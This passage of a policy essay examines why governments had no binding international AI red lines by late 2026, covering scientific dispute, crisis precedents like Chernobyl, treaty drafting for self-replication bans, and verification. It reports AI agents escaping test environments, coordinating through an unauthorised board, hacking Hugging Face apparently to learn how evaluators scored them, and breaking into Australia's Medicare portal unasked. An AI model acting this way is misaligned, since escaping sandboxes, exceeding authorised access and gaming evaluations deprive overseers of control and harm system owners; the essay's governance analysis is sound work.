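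States signed a binding agreement to protect the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol, while scientists still disagreed about the size of the danger and even about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. But governments knew that if CFCs were the problem, making less of them would reduce it, and they could measure how much each country made. Scientists have no equally simple remedy for loss of control over AI, other than not building the most capable systems.

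### Climate change and the limits of consensus

With climate change, by contrast, scientists came to agree on the cause, but emissions still rose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the science, published its first report in 1990 and by 2021 called human responsibility for warming unequivocal. States adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but the Paris Agreement lets each state choose its own target and does not legally require the state to meet it. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were over 60% higher in 2023 than in 1990.

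CFCs were a small part of the economy, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. The difference in the cost of giving them up seems to explain the two outcomes better than the difference in scientific certainty. If governments value frontier AI as highly as they value cheap energy, a scientific consensus on extinction risk would probably not have led them to agree to a cap on training by the end of 2026.

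### Which red lines depend on the dispute

Governments can support many of the proposed red lines without estimating the risk of extinction. A government can support a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons because it worries that a machine might misread a warning, or because it thinks a human should answer for such a decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a nonbinding affirmation that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though scientists had not agreed about the risk of losing control of AI.

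The case for banning AI-generated sexual images of children rests on harm that is already happening. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that such material now circulates more often. It was less certain about biological weapons, where AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs but the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers nevertheless added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice develop such weapons.

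To support a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, a government must believe that loss of control is possible, but not that it is likely. The probability matters most for the broad red lines, which would mean giving up large and fairly certain benefits. Before agreeing to a broad red line, a government would want to know how great the danger was and how soon it might arrive.

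The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI confines it to non-military matters, so the panel cannot assess nuclear command or autonomous weapons, two of the clearest narrow cases for a ban. Better scientific advice from the panel would therefore not have helped either ban.

### Whether governments have used the argument

No government appears to have publicly cited scientists' disagreement about catastrophic risk as its reason for refusing to negotiate red lines. In 2023 the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models had the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm. American officials have since objected mainly to giving international bodies authority over AI, an objection that more certainty about the risk would not answer. In a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini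 Vaishnaw, pointed to "significant evidence gaps", but he wanted countries to close them while continuing to innovate and did not present them as grounds for refusing limits. António Guterres welcomed the UN panel's July report by saying "the science is here", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026).

The closest example comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia opposed a preventive ban in a 2017 working paper, partly because no working examples of such weapons existed and people understood them only roughly. Russia was arguing about an unfamiliar technology, not about extinction, but it used uncertainty as a reason to oppose a ban, as this explanation predicts.

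Outside the debate on autonomous weapons, governments' silence about scientific doubt is weak evidence that such doubt played no part, because it can keep an issue low on a minister's list of priorities without being stated publicly. Russia had to give reasons for opposing a ban on autonomous weapons because a group of states was already calling for one by 2017. No state had formally proposed negotiations on a general set of AI red lines, so reluctant governments did not have to explain a refusal.

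## The lack of a catastrophe

Governments sometimes refuse a limit for years and then accept it within months of a disaster. States may have had no binding agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026 because AI had not yet caused a galvanizing incident, a harmful or frightening event that makes governments willing to accept limits they had refused. Such an incident could also make scientists' disagreements about risk matter less, since ministers would no longer need a forecast to believe that AI could cause a disaster.

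### Why a disaster might break the deadlock

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) made a detailed case for this view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. Chatham House, a London policy institute, published the paper in March 2026, a few months before the first serious AI incidents. The paper described binding coordination on frontier AI as close to impossible as things stood. In its account, the United States had no reason to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, China could not accept outsiders inspecting its models, and most other countries wanted access to AI more than they wanted strict rules.

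A crisis could change this by making inaction more damaging than cooperation. Officials would have less time to raise objections, and technical experts would gain authority. Governments that normally block proposals would find it harder to do so. The opportunity would be brief, because public attention would fade and the old interests would regain their influence.

In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon gave a more general account of such openings, which he called "policy windows". He argued that a window opens when people recognise a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. A disaster supplies only the recognised problem. Even when all three conditions are met, somebody has to use the window before it closes.

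The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits this account quite well. It made AI a public issue within weeks. Over the next year or so, governments founded AI safety institutes, the European Union added rules on general-purpose models to its AI Act, and 28 countries met at Bletchley Park, though nobody came with a draft treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect that a crisis could bring rapid and binding international change if governments prepare for it. The three crises they study in detail offer only modest evidence that the change would be binding.

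- The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues count this as the most successful response. But Basel III is a set of standards that each country's regulators put into law themselves, and it creates no treaty obligation.
- The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack changed little internationally.
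- COVID-19 is their example of failure, because governments blamed each other and competed for vaccines. It did eventually lead to a binding text, the pandemic agreement of 2025, though without the United States and with no power of enforcement.

The crisis they rate highest produced no treaty, while the one they rate lowest led to a weak treaty after five years. Their best evidence that a crisis can produce binding law quickly is the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which they discuss only briefly.

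Wilkinson and colleagues mainly recommend drafting treaties in advance. States would agree on the scope, main obligations and wording before a crisis, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement until later. The text would be divided into modules so that governments could choose the parts that fitted the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a group of powerful greenhouse gases to the ozone treaty. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough states were ready to adopt it.

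The prepared texts would include red lines slightly different in kind from those in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Crossing one would trigger an agreed response, such as a duty to report that someone had used AI to design a biological weapon. States might accept such a trigger more easily than a prohibition, since it commits them to act together only after something has gone wrong.

### Three nuclear accidents

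Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation. The Soviet government, which had said nothing, admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. Fallout contaminated farmland across much of Europe.

On 26 September, five months after the explosion, states adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first requires states to promptly warn others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The second sets out how states ask for and provide emergency help. The first was in force by the end of October.

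This speed depended on earlier work. The IAEA had both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, the Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in the two years before the accident. Hans Blix, its director general, could therefore offer governments a nearly complete solution to an obvious problem.

Neither convention limited which reactors a state could build or how it could run them. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994, and it relies largely on national regulation and review by other states. Even the standard example of a disaster producing binding law began with duties to warn and help, so it is weak evidence that an AI disaster would quickly lead to a prohibition.

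Seven years earlier, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had frightened the American public but had not led to a treaty. A cooling failure on 28 March 1979 caused a partial meltdown. The plant released very little radiation, but around 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened their rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry set up an organisation to inspect its own plants. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own safety rules, but they saw the accident as a failure of American regulation that the United States could correct without them.

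The accident nevertheless made later cooperation easier. It led the IAEA to offer safety reviews to countries that asked for them, and it led to the creation of the American inspection body. Both were useful after the larger accident at Chernobyl, when the world's nuclear operators formed an association modelled on the American body.

The size of a disaster does not determine the response either. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but states adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 safety treaty to set stricter reactor standards. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration.

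### Five conditions for an agreement

Comparing these accidents with the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests five conditions that make an agreement more likely after a shock:

- An institution already exists that can bring hostile states together and draft a text.
- Everyone can see what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests point the same way, at least for a while.
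- A technical or legal solution is available.

The list is a useful guide, but it comes from a handful of well-known cases, and whoever draws it up already knows how those cases ended. The fourth condition is close to circular, because governments whose interests align are by definition more likely to agree. To apply it before the outcome is known, an observer has to look at what governments say they want and what they would have to give up.

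COVID-19 met some of the conditions but not others. The harm was enormous and worldwide, and the World Health Organization already existed. But governments disputed whether the virus had spread from animals or from a laboratory, and that dispute became part of the wider quarrel between the United States and China.

### Agreements made before any disaster

States have agreed to some treaties without a disaster to prompt them. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, where neither had caused a catastrophe. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons into orbit, which no state had done. In 1995, states banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely in war.

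In each case states gave up something they did not yet depend on. An orbiting nuclear weapon offered few advantages over a missile on the ground, and Antarctica had little military value. States lost fairly little by agreeing early, and agreement would probably have become harder once armed forces had built programmes around what was banned.

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons looks much like these treaties. No government has publicly said that it wants to hand that decision to a machine, so governments would give up little by promising not to. The lack of a catastrophe therefore poorly explains why there was no such ban. It better explains why there was no cap on training, which would mean giving up a lot.

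The Cuban missile crisis is an intermediate case. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of war was enough to bring about these agreements without mass casualties. But the two sides had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and both already understood what a nuclear war would do.

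### The AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems without permission. Until then, anyone who attributed the lack of an agreement to the lack of a catastrophe could say that nothing like one had happened with AI.

The largest known incident happened in July. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluators were scoring them.

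Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed an intrusion by one of its models. Google also confirmed intrusions by its models.

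The case with the clearest effect on a government happened in Australia. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

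Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's security team recorded it by 12 August, after searching through billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed the agency in charge of Medicare, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September in New York, the same day that the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI. The agent had obtained no personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the data as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. His concern was that the agent had broken in without being asked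 to.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) soon began a rapid review with the country's cyber agencies and AI Safety Institute. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered what companies should have to report and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported.

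On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking security rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The government would also consider making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the recommendations themselves created no duty to report, and the government did not plan to legislate until 2027.

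California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Internationally, the United States and China made a narrow deal to alert each other to AI incidents, and the Australian review was meant to inform work on common global standards for reporting them. These steps would help governments learn about incidents sooner, but none would forbid anything under international law.

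### How the incidents compare with the nuclear accidents

The table scores the nuclear accidents and the AI incidents of 2026 against the five conditions. The scores are judgements, and those for politics are the hardest to make.

| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
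| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Little |
| Aligned politics | No | Yes | No | No |
| Available solution | At national level | Yes | Yes | For reporting, not for a ban |
| International result | Voluntary safety reviews | Two conventions in five months | Non-binding action plan | Deal on incident alerts |

The UN's scientific panel could explain the Hugging Face attack within about two months, but it had no power to inspect companies. There was no AI agency comparable to the IAEA. National AI safety institutes had technical staff, but Wilkinson and colleagues thought the institutes would need formal powers to act in a crisis.

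*Clear attribution.* The companies traced the intrusions to their own models and admitted them, so the source was not disputed as it was with COVID-19. But governments depended on the companies for this information, whereas Sweden could measure Soviet fallout without Soviet help. Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it, 83 days after the event, and a company that wanted to hide a breach might have succeeded.

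*Harm across borders.* An American company's agent entered an Australian government server but did little damage. All the known intrusions came from American developers, and China had no comparable failure of its own to explain. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to be most productive when it hurts all the major powers equally, because none of them can then treat it as somebody else's failure.

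On the day Albanese disclosed the breach, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other AI companies asked the UN for some kind of regulation, so the industry was not uniformly opposed. But the American government told the Security Council the same day that it would not accept global governance of AI. Countries that did want to act, such as Australia, had no authority over how American companies trained their models.

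Governments could have adapted incident-reporting rules from aviation and cybersecurity, but they had no agreed text for a prohibition. Breaking into computers was already a crime in most countries, but nobody had instructed the Medicare agent to do it. A useful red line would have had to bind the developer and specify how reliably a model must avoid such behaviour before anyone may run it. No state had drafted such a rule when the incidents occurred, and little time remained before the deadline.

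In all three nuclear accidents, an institution was available and the cause was clear, so neither condition can explain why only Chernobyl led to a treaty. Chernobyl differed in its harm to other countries and in its politics, which suggests that these conditions matter most. Preparation probably explains why states needed only five months to agree on a treaty, but not why they wanted one. A finished draft on AI red lines would have helped in September 2026 only if the United States had been willing to consider it, or if other states had decided to go ahead without the United States.

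### Whether the harm was too small to count

By late September, AI agents had attacked real companies and a government, the Security Council had met, and leaders from most countries had raised AI at the UN. Governments took the danger seriously enough to plan laws and exchange alerts, but they did not start negotiating red lines. The simplest version of the explanation, that governments were only waiting for AI to do something alarming, is therefore wrong.

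A stricter version of this explanation is still plausible, in which governments act only after deaths, a long power cut or very large financial losses. The incidents of 2026 were nowhere near that severe. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach "minor", while warning that a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious. The year's incidents were closer to Three Mile Island than to Chernobyl, in that they were frightening and embarrassing and prompted mostly domestic reforms.

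There was also little time to negotiate a treaty. The conventions that followed Chernobyl took five months, and only about ten weeks passed between Albanese's announcement and early December, so the lack of a finished treaty by then is almost no evidence of how governments respond to AI incidents. It is more informative that no government asked to negotiate one, since that can be done in a day. In November, António Guterres could have cited all of these incidents, but the only binding treaty he asked for was on autonomous weapons, which none of the incidents had involved.

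The explanation fits some red lines better than others. An AI agent that hacks a website gives governments a reason to restrict autonomous hacking, but hardly any new reason to ban AI from nuclear command. AI-generated sexual images of children have already caused harm many times, and there is still no treaty. Kingdon's account may help explain this, because such harm reaches victims one by one, so there may never be a single day on which every government has to respond.

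A larger disaster would therefore have made some international agreement more likely, but probably not a broad red line by the end of 2026. Judging by what followed Chernobyl, governments would first have agreed to warn each other sooner and to help each other respond. They would have needed more time and a change in American policy to agree on a limit to AI development that bound the leading developers.

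### Whether a crisis would bring good rules

A limited disaster could frighten rival governments into competing harder, though some people hope for one because they expect it to make governments cooperate. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States responded by spending far more on science and rockets. The two countries did not agree on the Outer Space Treaty until a decade later.

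How governments respond to a catastrophe depends largely on whom they blame. If an AI system causes harm by accident, its developer's rivals can see that the same thing might happen to them. After a deliberate attack, the victim has a reason to build stronger AI for defence and retaliation. According to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026), Australia's cyber agency warned in October 2026 of an "unprecedented" threat from foreign governments using AI to attack networks, and named hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea. Marles, who is also the defence minister, urged people to update their computers and "harden their systems". If governments come to see AI mainly as a weapon in hostile hands, they will have less reason to limit their own.

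Rules written in a hurry can also be bad ones. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that crises often produce governance, but that it may be neither effective nor fair. Poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little say in the banking rules that followed. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend defined triggers and judicial limits for emergency powers over AI, because governments may otherwise misuse them. An emergency rule might also be too specific to the last accident to prevent the next one. After the Medicare breach, for example, a government could have banned AI agents from official websites, which would have inconvenienced researchers and done nothing about an agent that ignores its instructions.

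These objections are a reason to prepare for a crisis rather than wait for one. But governments would have no chance to use those preparations if the first AI catastrophe were a permanent loss of human control. They could learn from Chernobyl because the accident ended and they still had the power to write new rules.

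## The difficulty of defining what to forbid

One explanation for the lack of a binding agreement is that rules on AI red lines are too hard to write. Nearly everyone opposes AI that escapes human control, but a treaty has to state which acts a government must not commit and which it must prevent. When AI agents broke into outside computers in 2026, no state had a draft rule to propose.

Before a government signs a treaty, its lawyers compare the text with what its armed forces, agencies and companies already do. If they can't tell whether an existing programme would become illegal, they may well advise against signing. A government that signs usually needs a national law to bind its companies, and courts in many countries will not convict anyone under a law too vague to follow. Governments also fear that a rival will read an ambiguous article less strictly than they do.

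In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues proposed three tests for a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, violations should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply in the same way everywhere. They conceded that some of their nine examples do not meet all three tests. Countries define defamation differently, for instance, and protect different groups from discrimination.

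### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and inputs

A ban on mass surveillance is a red line on a *use*. "Mass" is hard to define, because police forces already search camera footage by computer and no particular number of cameras makes this unacceptable. The European Union chose the narrower target of banning certain kinds of real-time remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in live video, in its AI Act, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*.

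Bans on self-replication, evading shutdown and power-seeking are red lines on *behaviours*. The same post suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. But an agent that installs a useful program arguably meets that definition.

A red line on a *capability* forbids a system that could do something, even if it never does. The usual example is help with biological weapons. Russell and colleagues point out that advice is hard to judge without knowing the user's intent and background knowledge. Instructions that are useless to a novice may be what a trained microbiologist lacks. One way to measure help is an uplift study, which compares how well people perform with and without AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a December 2025 meeting in London where experts proposed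 this method for a red line on manipulation. A treaty would still have to specify how much improvement is too much, and for which users.

A red line on an *input* limits what goes into making a system, usually compute, the amount of calculation used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, four times the cap. A numerical limit leaves little room to argue about whether a run is too large. But compute is only a rough measure of danger, and better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount. The draft would therefore let the head of a technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, the United States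 and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

A cap on training is easier to define than a ban on weapons advice, though it would restrict AI development far more. A ban on superintelligence is harder to define. The same draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at building superintelligence.

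### The Beijing statement of 2024

Scientists had tried to word a set of red lines well before the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

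- have the ability to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist
- act to unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines

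The last four lines depend on the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently", and a treaty would need a threshold for each. The signatories recognised this problem and called for methods of putting the lines into practice before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. The first line, on self-replication, is a fair test of how hard the drafting would be, because it has no such word and, according to the post on the OECD's site, self-replication is easier to define than power-seeking.

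### Drafting a ban on self-replication

A negotiator might start with the sentence "no AI system may replicate itself without human approval". But treaties bind states, so the article would have to specify what states must prohibit.

Negotiators cannot finish wording a ban on self-replication until governments decide whether to forbid the act or the ability. Russell and colleagues would ban the act of making copies autonomously. The Beijing statement would ban the ability, including the ability to create new systems that are at least as capable. An example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would forbid even developing a system that could replicate itself without authorisation. The core of an AI system is a file of numbers called weights, and an agent that can operate a computer can copy that file if it has access to it. A ban on the ability could therefore outlaw many useful agents, while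 a ban on the act would let companies build them if they prevented unauthorised copying.

"Replicate" also covers a lot of ordinary computing. Cloud services start extra copies of a chatbot when demand rises, engineers keep backups, and an agent with a long task may start several helpers that run on the same model. Some researchers develop programs in a simulation by repeatedly copying the best candidates and altering the copies. Replication is mainly dangerous when a copy runs somewhere its operator cannot stop it, so the definition should probably depend on whether the operator has control of the copy.

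An exception for human approval creates a loophole, because a criminal who orders an AI to spread across hacked computers has explicitly approved the copying. The article therefore has to specify whose approval counts and whether one general permission is enough. Cloud services could hardly work if a person had to approve every copy, but a company that could approve unlimited copying in advance would face no real restriction. The Beijing statement's phrase "approval and assistance" is also ambiguous, since a system might cross the line if it lacked either one, or only if it lacked both.

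It is also difficult to decide whether failed attempts should count as violations. An agent might try to send its weights to an outside server and be blocked by a firewall. If only successful copying counts, regulators may not learn of the problem until the last safeguard has failed, but counting attempts gives companies a reason not to look for them. Criminal law usually distinguishes attempts from accidents by a person's intent, which is contested for AI. The article could instead describe the steps the system took and require companies to report them.

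Safety researchers test whether models will copy themselves by giving them the chance, so the article needs an exemption for research. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from their test environments, so the exemption should cover only properly isolated tests.

A more careful article might read:

1. Each Party shall prohibit any person or public body under its jurisdiction from operating an AI system that places a working copy of itself on a computer, unless the computer's owner has agreed and a named person responsible for the system has approved the copying in advance, set a maximum number of copies and kept the means to stop them all.
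2. Paragraph 1 does not apply to tests on a network that no copy can leave.
3. Each Party shall require operators to report any steps by an AI system that would have led to a violation of paragraph 1 if no safeguard had intervened.
4. "Working copy" means the system's weights, altered or not, together with the software needed to run them.

The table applies the original sentence and the longer article to six cases.

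| Case | Original sentence | Longer article |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts extra copies of a chatbot when demand rises | Unclear | Legal, up to the approved maximum |
| An agent secretly copies itself to a rented server | Illegal | Illegal |
| A criminal orders an AI to spread across hacked computers | Legal | Illegal |
| A model copies itself, unasked, in an isolated test | Illegal | Legal |
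| A firewall stops a model from copying itself | Unclear | Legal, but the operator must report it |
| A company has its AI design and train a more capable successor | Unclear | Legal |

The longer article still has gaps. It doesn't define "AI system", and the definition in the draft superintelligence treaty may be broad enough to include spellcheckers, according to its own commentary. An agent could also rent access to its own model through the developer's website without placing a copy anywhere. But these are ordinary drafting problems, and lawyers and engineers could probably solve most of them within months if governments asked them to.

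The last row of the table is a bigger concern because the longer article omits self-improvement, which the Beijing statement also covers. Participants at the London meeting noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit would look arbitrary. Companies have tried to set one, and *AI red lines*, a research agenda that the French Center for AI Safety published in November 2025, quotes a threshold from OpenAI's safety framework. A model would cross it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Developers could measure this, but only after months of very rapid progress. OpenAI's earlier warning sign is a "superhuman research scientist agent", which also needs a definition.

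### Why a ban on AI nuclear launch is easier to write

A ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons could be one sentence: "Each Party undertakes that only a human being shall decide to use a nuclear weapon." This wording needs no definition of AI because it specifies who must decide.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a launch is unmistakable. No company launches missiles as part of its normal business, so the ban would not accidentally prohibit innocent activity. Nuclear-armed states also already have rules about who may order a launch, so it is much clearer whose approval counts. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping used similar wording in their non-binding affirmation of November 2024.

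Some cases would still be difficult. A leader with a few minutes to decide might simply follow a computer's recommendation. The Future Society reports that experts in London called this "rubber-stamping" and thought it would always be hard to detect in military systems. Russia reportedly keeps a Cold War system, Perimeter, that can pass on launch orders if an attack kills the country's leaders. Negotiators would have to decide whether an order given in advance counts as a human decision. They would also have to define "critical command-and-control decisions", a phrase in the Global Call's example. States could forbid a fully automatic launch without settling these questions first.

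### How earlier treaties handled vague terms

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. As with biological weapons, a fixed list would soon have gone out of date. Article II therefore treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", a rule known as the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

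Because a state can lie about its intentions, the type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the stated purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, published by National Authority CWC, the Indian agency that implements the convention, explains that this more objective test guards against abuse of the test of intent. For example, a laboratory that claims to be doing medical research cannot justify keeping tonnes of nerve agent.

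The convention also has three lists of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The ban covers more than the listed chemicals. This mattered in March 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but kept them off the lists, partly to protect their intelligence sources. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that using them as weapons was illegal even before they were listed. In November 2019, states agreed to add Novichoks to the strictest list. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recommended that states also reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion.

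A similar criterion could work for the misuse of AI. A treaty could forbid anyone to develop or supply an AI system for making biological weapons, without listing every dangerous question a user might ask. Inspectors could also check whether a system's access fits its stated purpose, since an agent that answers customers' questions doesn't need to rent servers. The criterion would help much less with loss of control, because the developer doesn't intend it, as when OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal without being told to.

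The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, forbids most of them to manufacture nuclear weapons but defines neither "nuclear weapon" nor "manufacture". In 1968 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told senators that the purpose of an activity would help to show whether a state had broken the ban on manufacture. The treaty could leave "nuclear weapon" undefined because governments broadly agreed on what one was. They have no comparable shared idea of a self-replicating AI, so the treaty is a better precedent for banning AI from launching nuclear weapons than for banning self-replicating AI.

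A dispute over a definition can block a treaty. UN members began work on a comprehensive convention against terrorism in 2000 and have been stuck for years, largely over whether it should cover armed struggle against foreign occupation and the actions of state forces. Lawyers could draft either version, but governments disagree about which one they want. States had more success with specific acts, adopting treaties against terrorist bombings in 1997 and nuclear terrorism in 2005.

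### Whether definitions were the obstacle

By early December 2026, governments had not tried to define a general set of AI red lines in any mandated negotiation, so disagreement over definitions cannot have ended one. Even the long-running talks on autonomous weapons, which the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI said lacked an agreed definition, had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Negotiators usually settle definitions after they receive a mandate, but the lack of a text may have discouraged governments from starting negotiations.

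The Global Call's organisers deliberately left the red lines unspecified. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, wrote that naming a specific line would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". He said that even the core team was unsure of the wording, and that some versions would have done more harm than good. The center's research agenda gives an example of that risk. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019, but a ban on models as capable as its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

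Critics thought the call was too generic. Segerie replied that it named the risks and demanded firm prohibitions, though some of the examples had grey areas. He also argued that even an arbitrary threshold can be useful, as in aviation safety, and that a technical body could set and update the details outside the treaty.

The open wording probably helped gather signatures, but it gave diplomats no draft treaty to circulate. Austria circulated a draft landmine treaty within weeks of Lloyd Axworthy's speech in October 1996. Two months after the Global Call's launch, its organisers' research agenda still listed treaty language as work to be done. The 76 participants at the London meeting suggested many prohibitions but did not fully agree on any of them. They broadly preferred gradual steps through existing laws and coalitions to waiting for an ambitious treaty, and several wanted to apply the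 existing weapons conventions to AI instead of negotiating new ones. In 2026 the campaign published more detailed examples, including several kinds of cyberattack, but still did not endorse a specific line.

A finished draft would have saved time for any government that wanted to start negotiations. But a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons needed very little drafting, so the difficulty of definition does not explain why states had still not made it binding two years after Biden and Xi agreed on its substance. Definition would have been a much more serious obstacle to a limit on AI self-improvement, because governments would first have had to agree on how much they were willing to slow AI research.

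## The difficulty of checking compliance

A government may want a limit on AI but refuse to accept one because it cannot check whether its rivals would comply. Suppose a carelessly built AI system would help terrorists make a biological weapon. A country that secures its own systems still faces the danger from everyone else's, and it has also slowed its own industry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to explain why states may accept limits only with verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. According to this explanation, states had no binding red lines by the end of 2026 because they had no reliable way to check compliance.

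### What inspectors would need to find out

Baker and colleagues wrote their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, after interviewing 18 experts. The other detailed study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if each was willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Scher later helped write the draft treaty against superintelligence, and so has some interest in showing that verification can work.

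Baker and colleagues break the task down into four questions about each developer:

- Did it use its chips in the way it reported?
- Did the models, data and code it reported follow the rules?
- Did it leave out some of the work in its known data centres?
- Does it have chips that nobody knows about?

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

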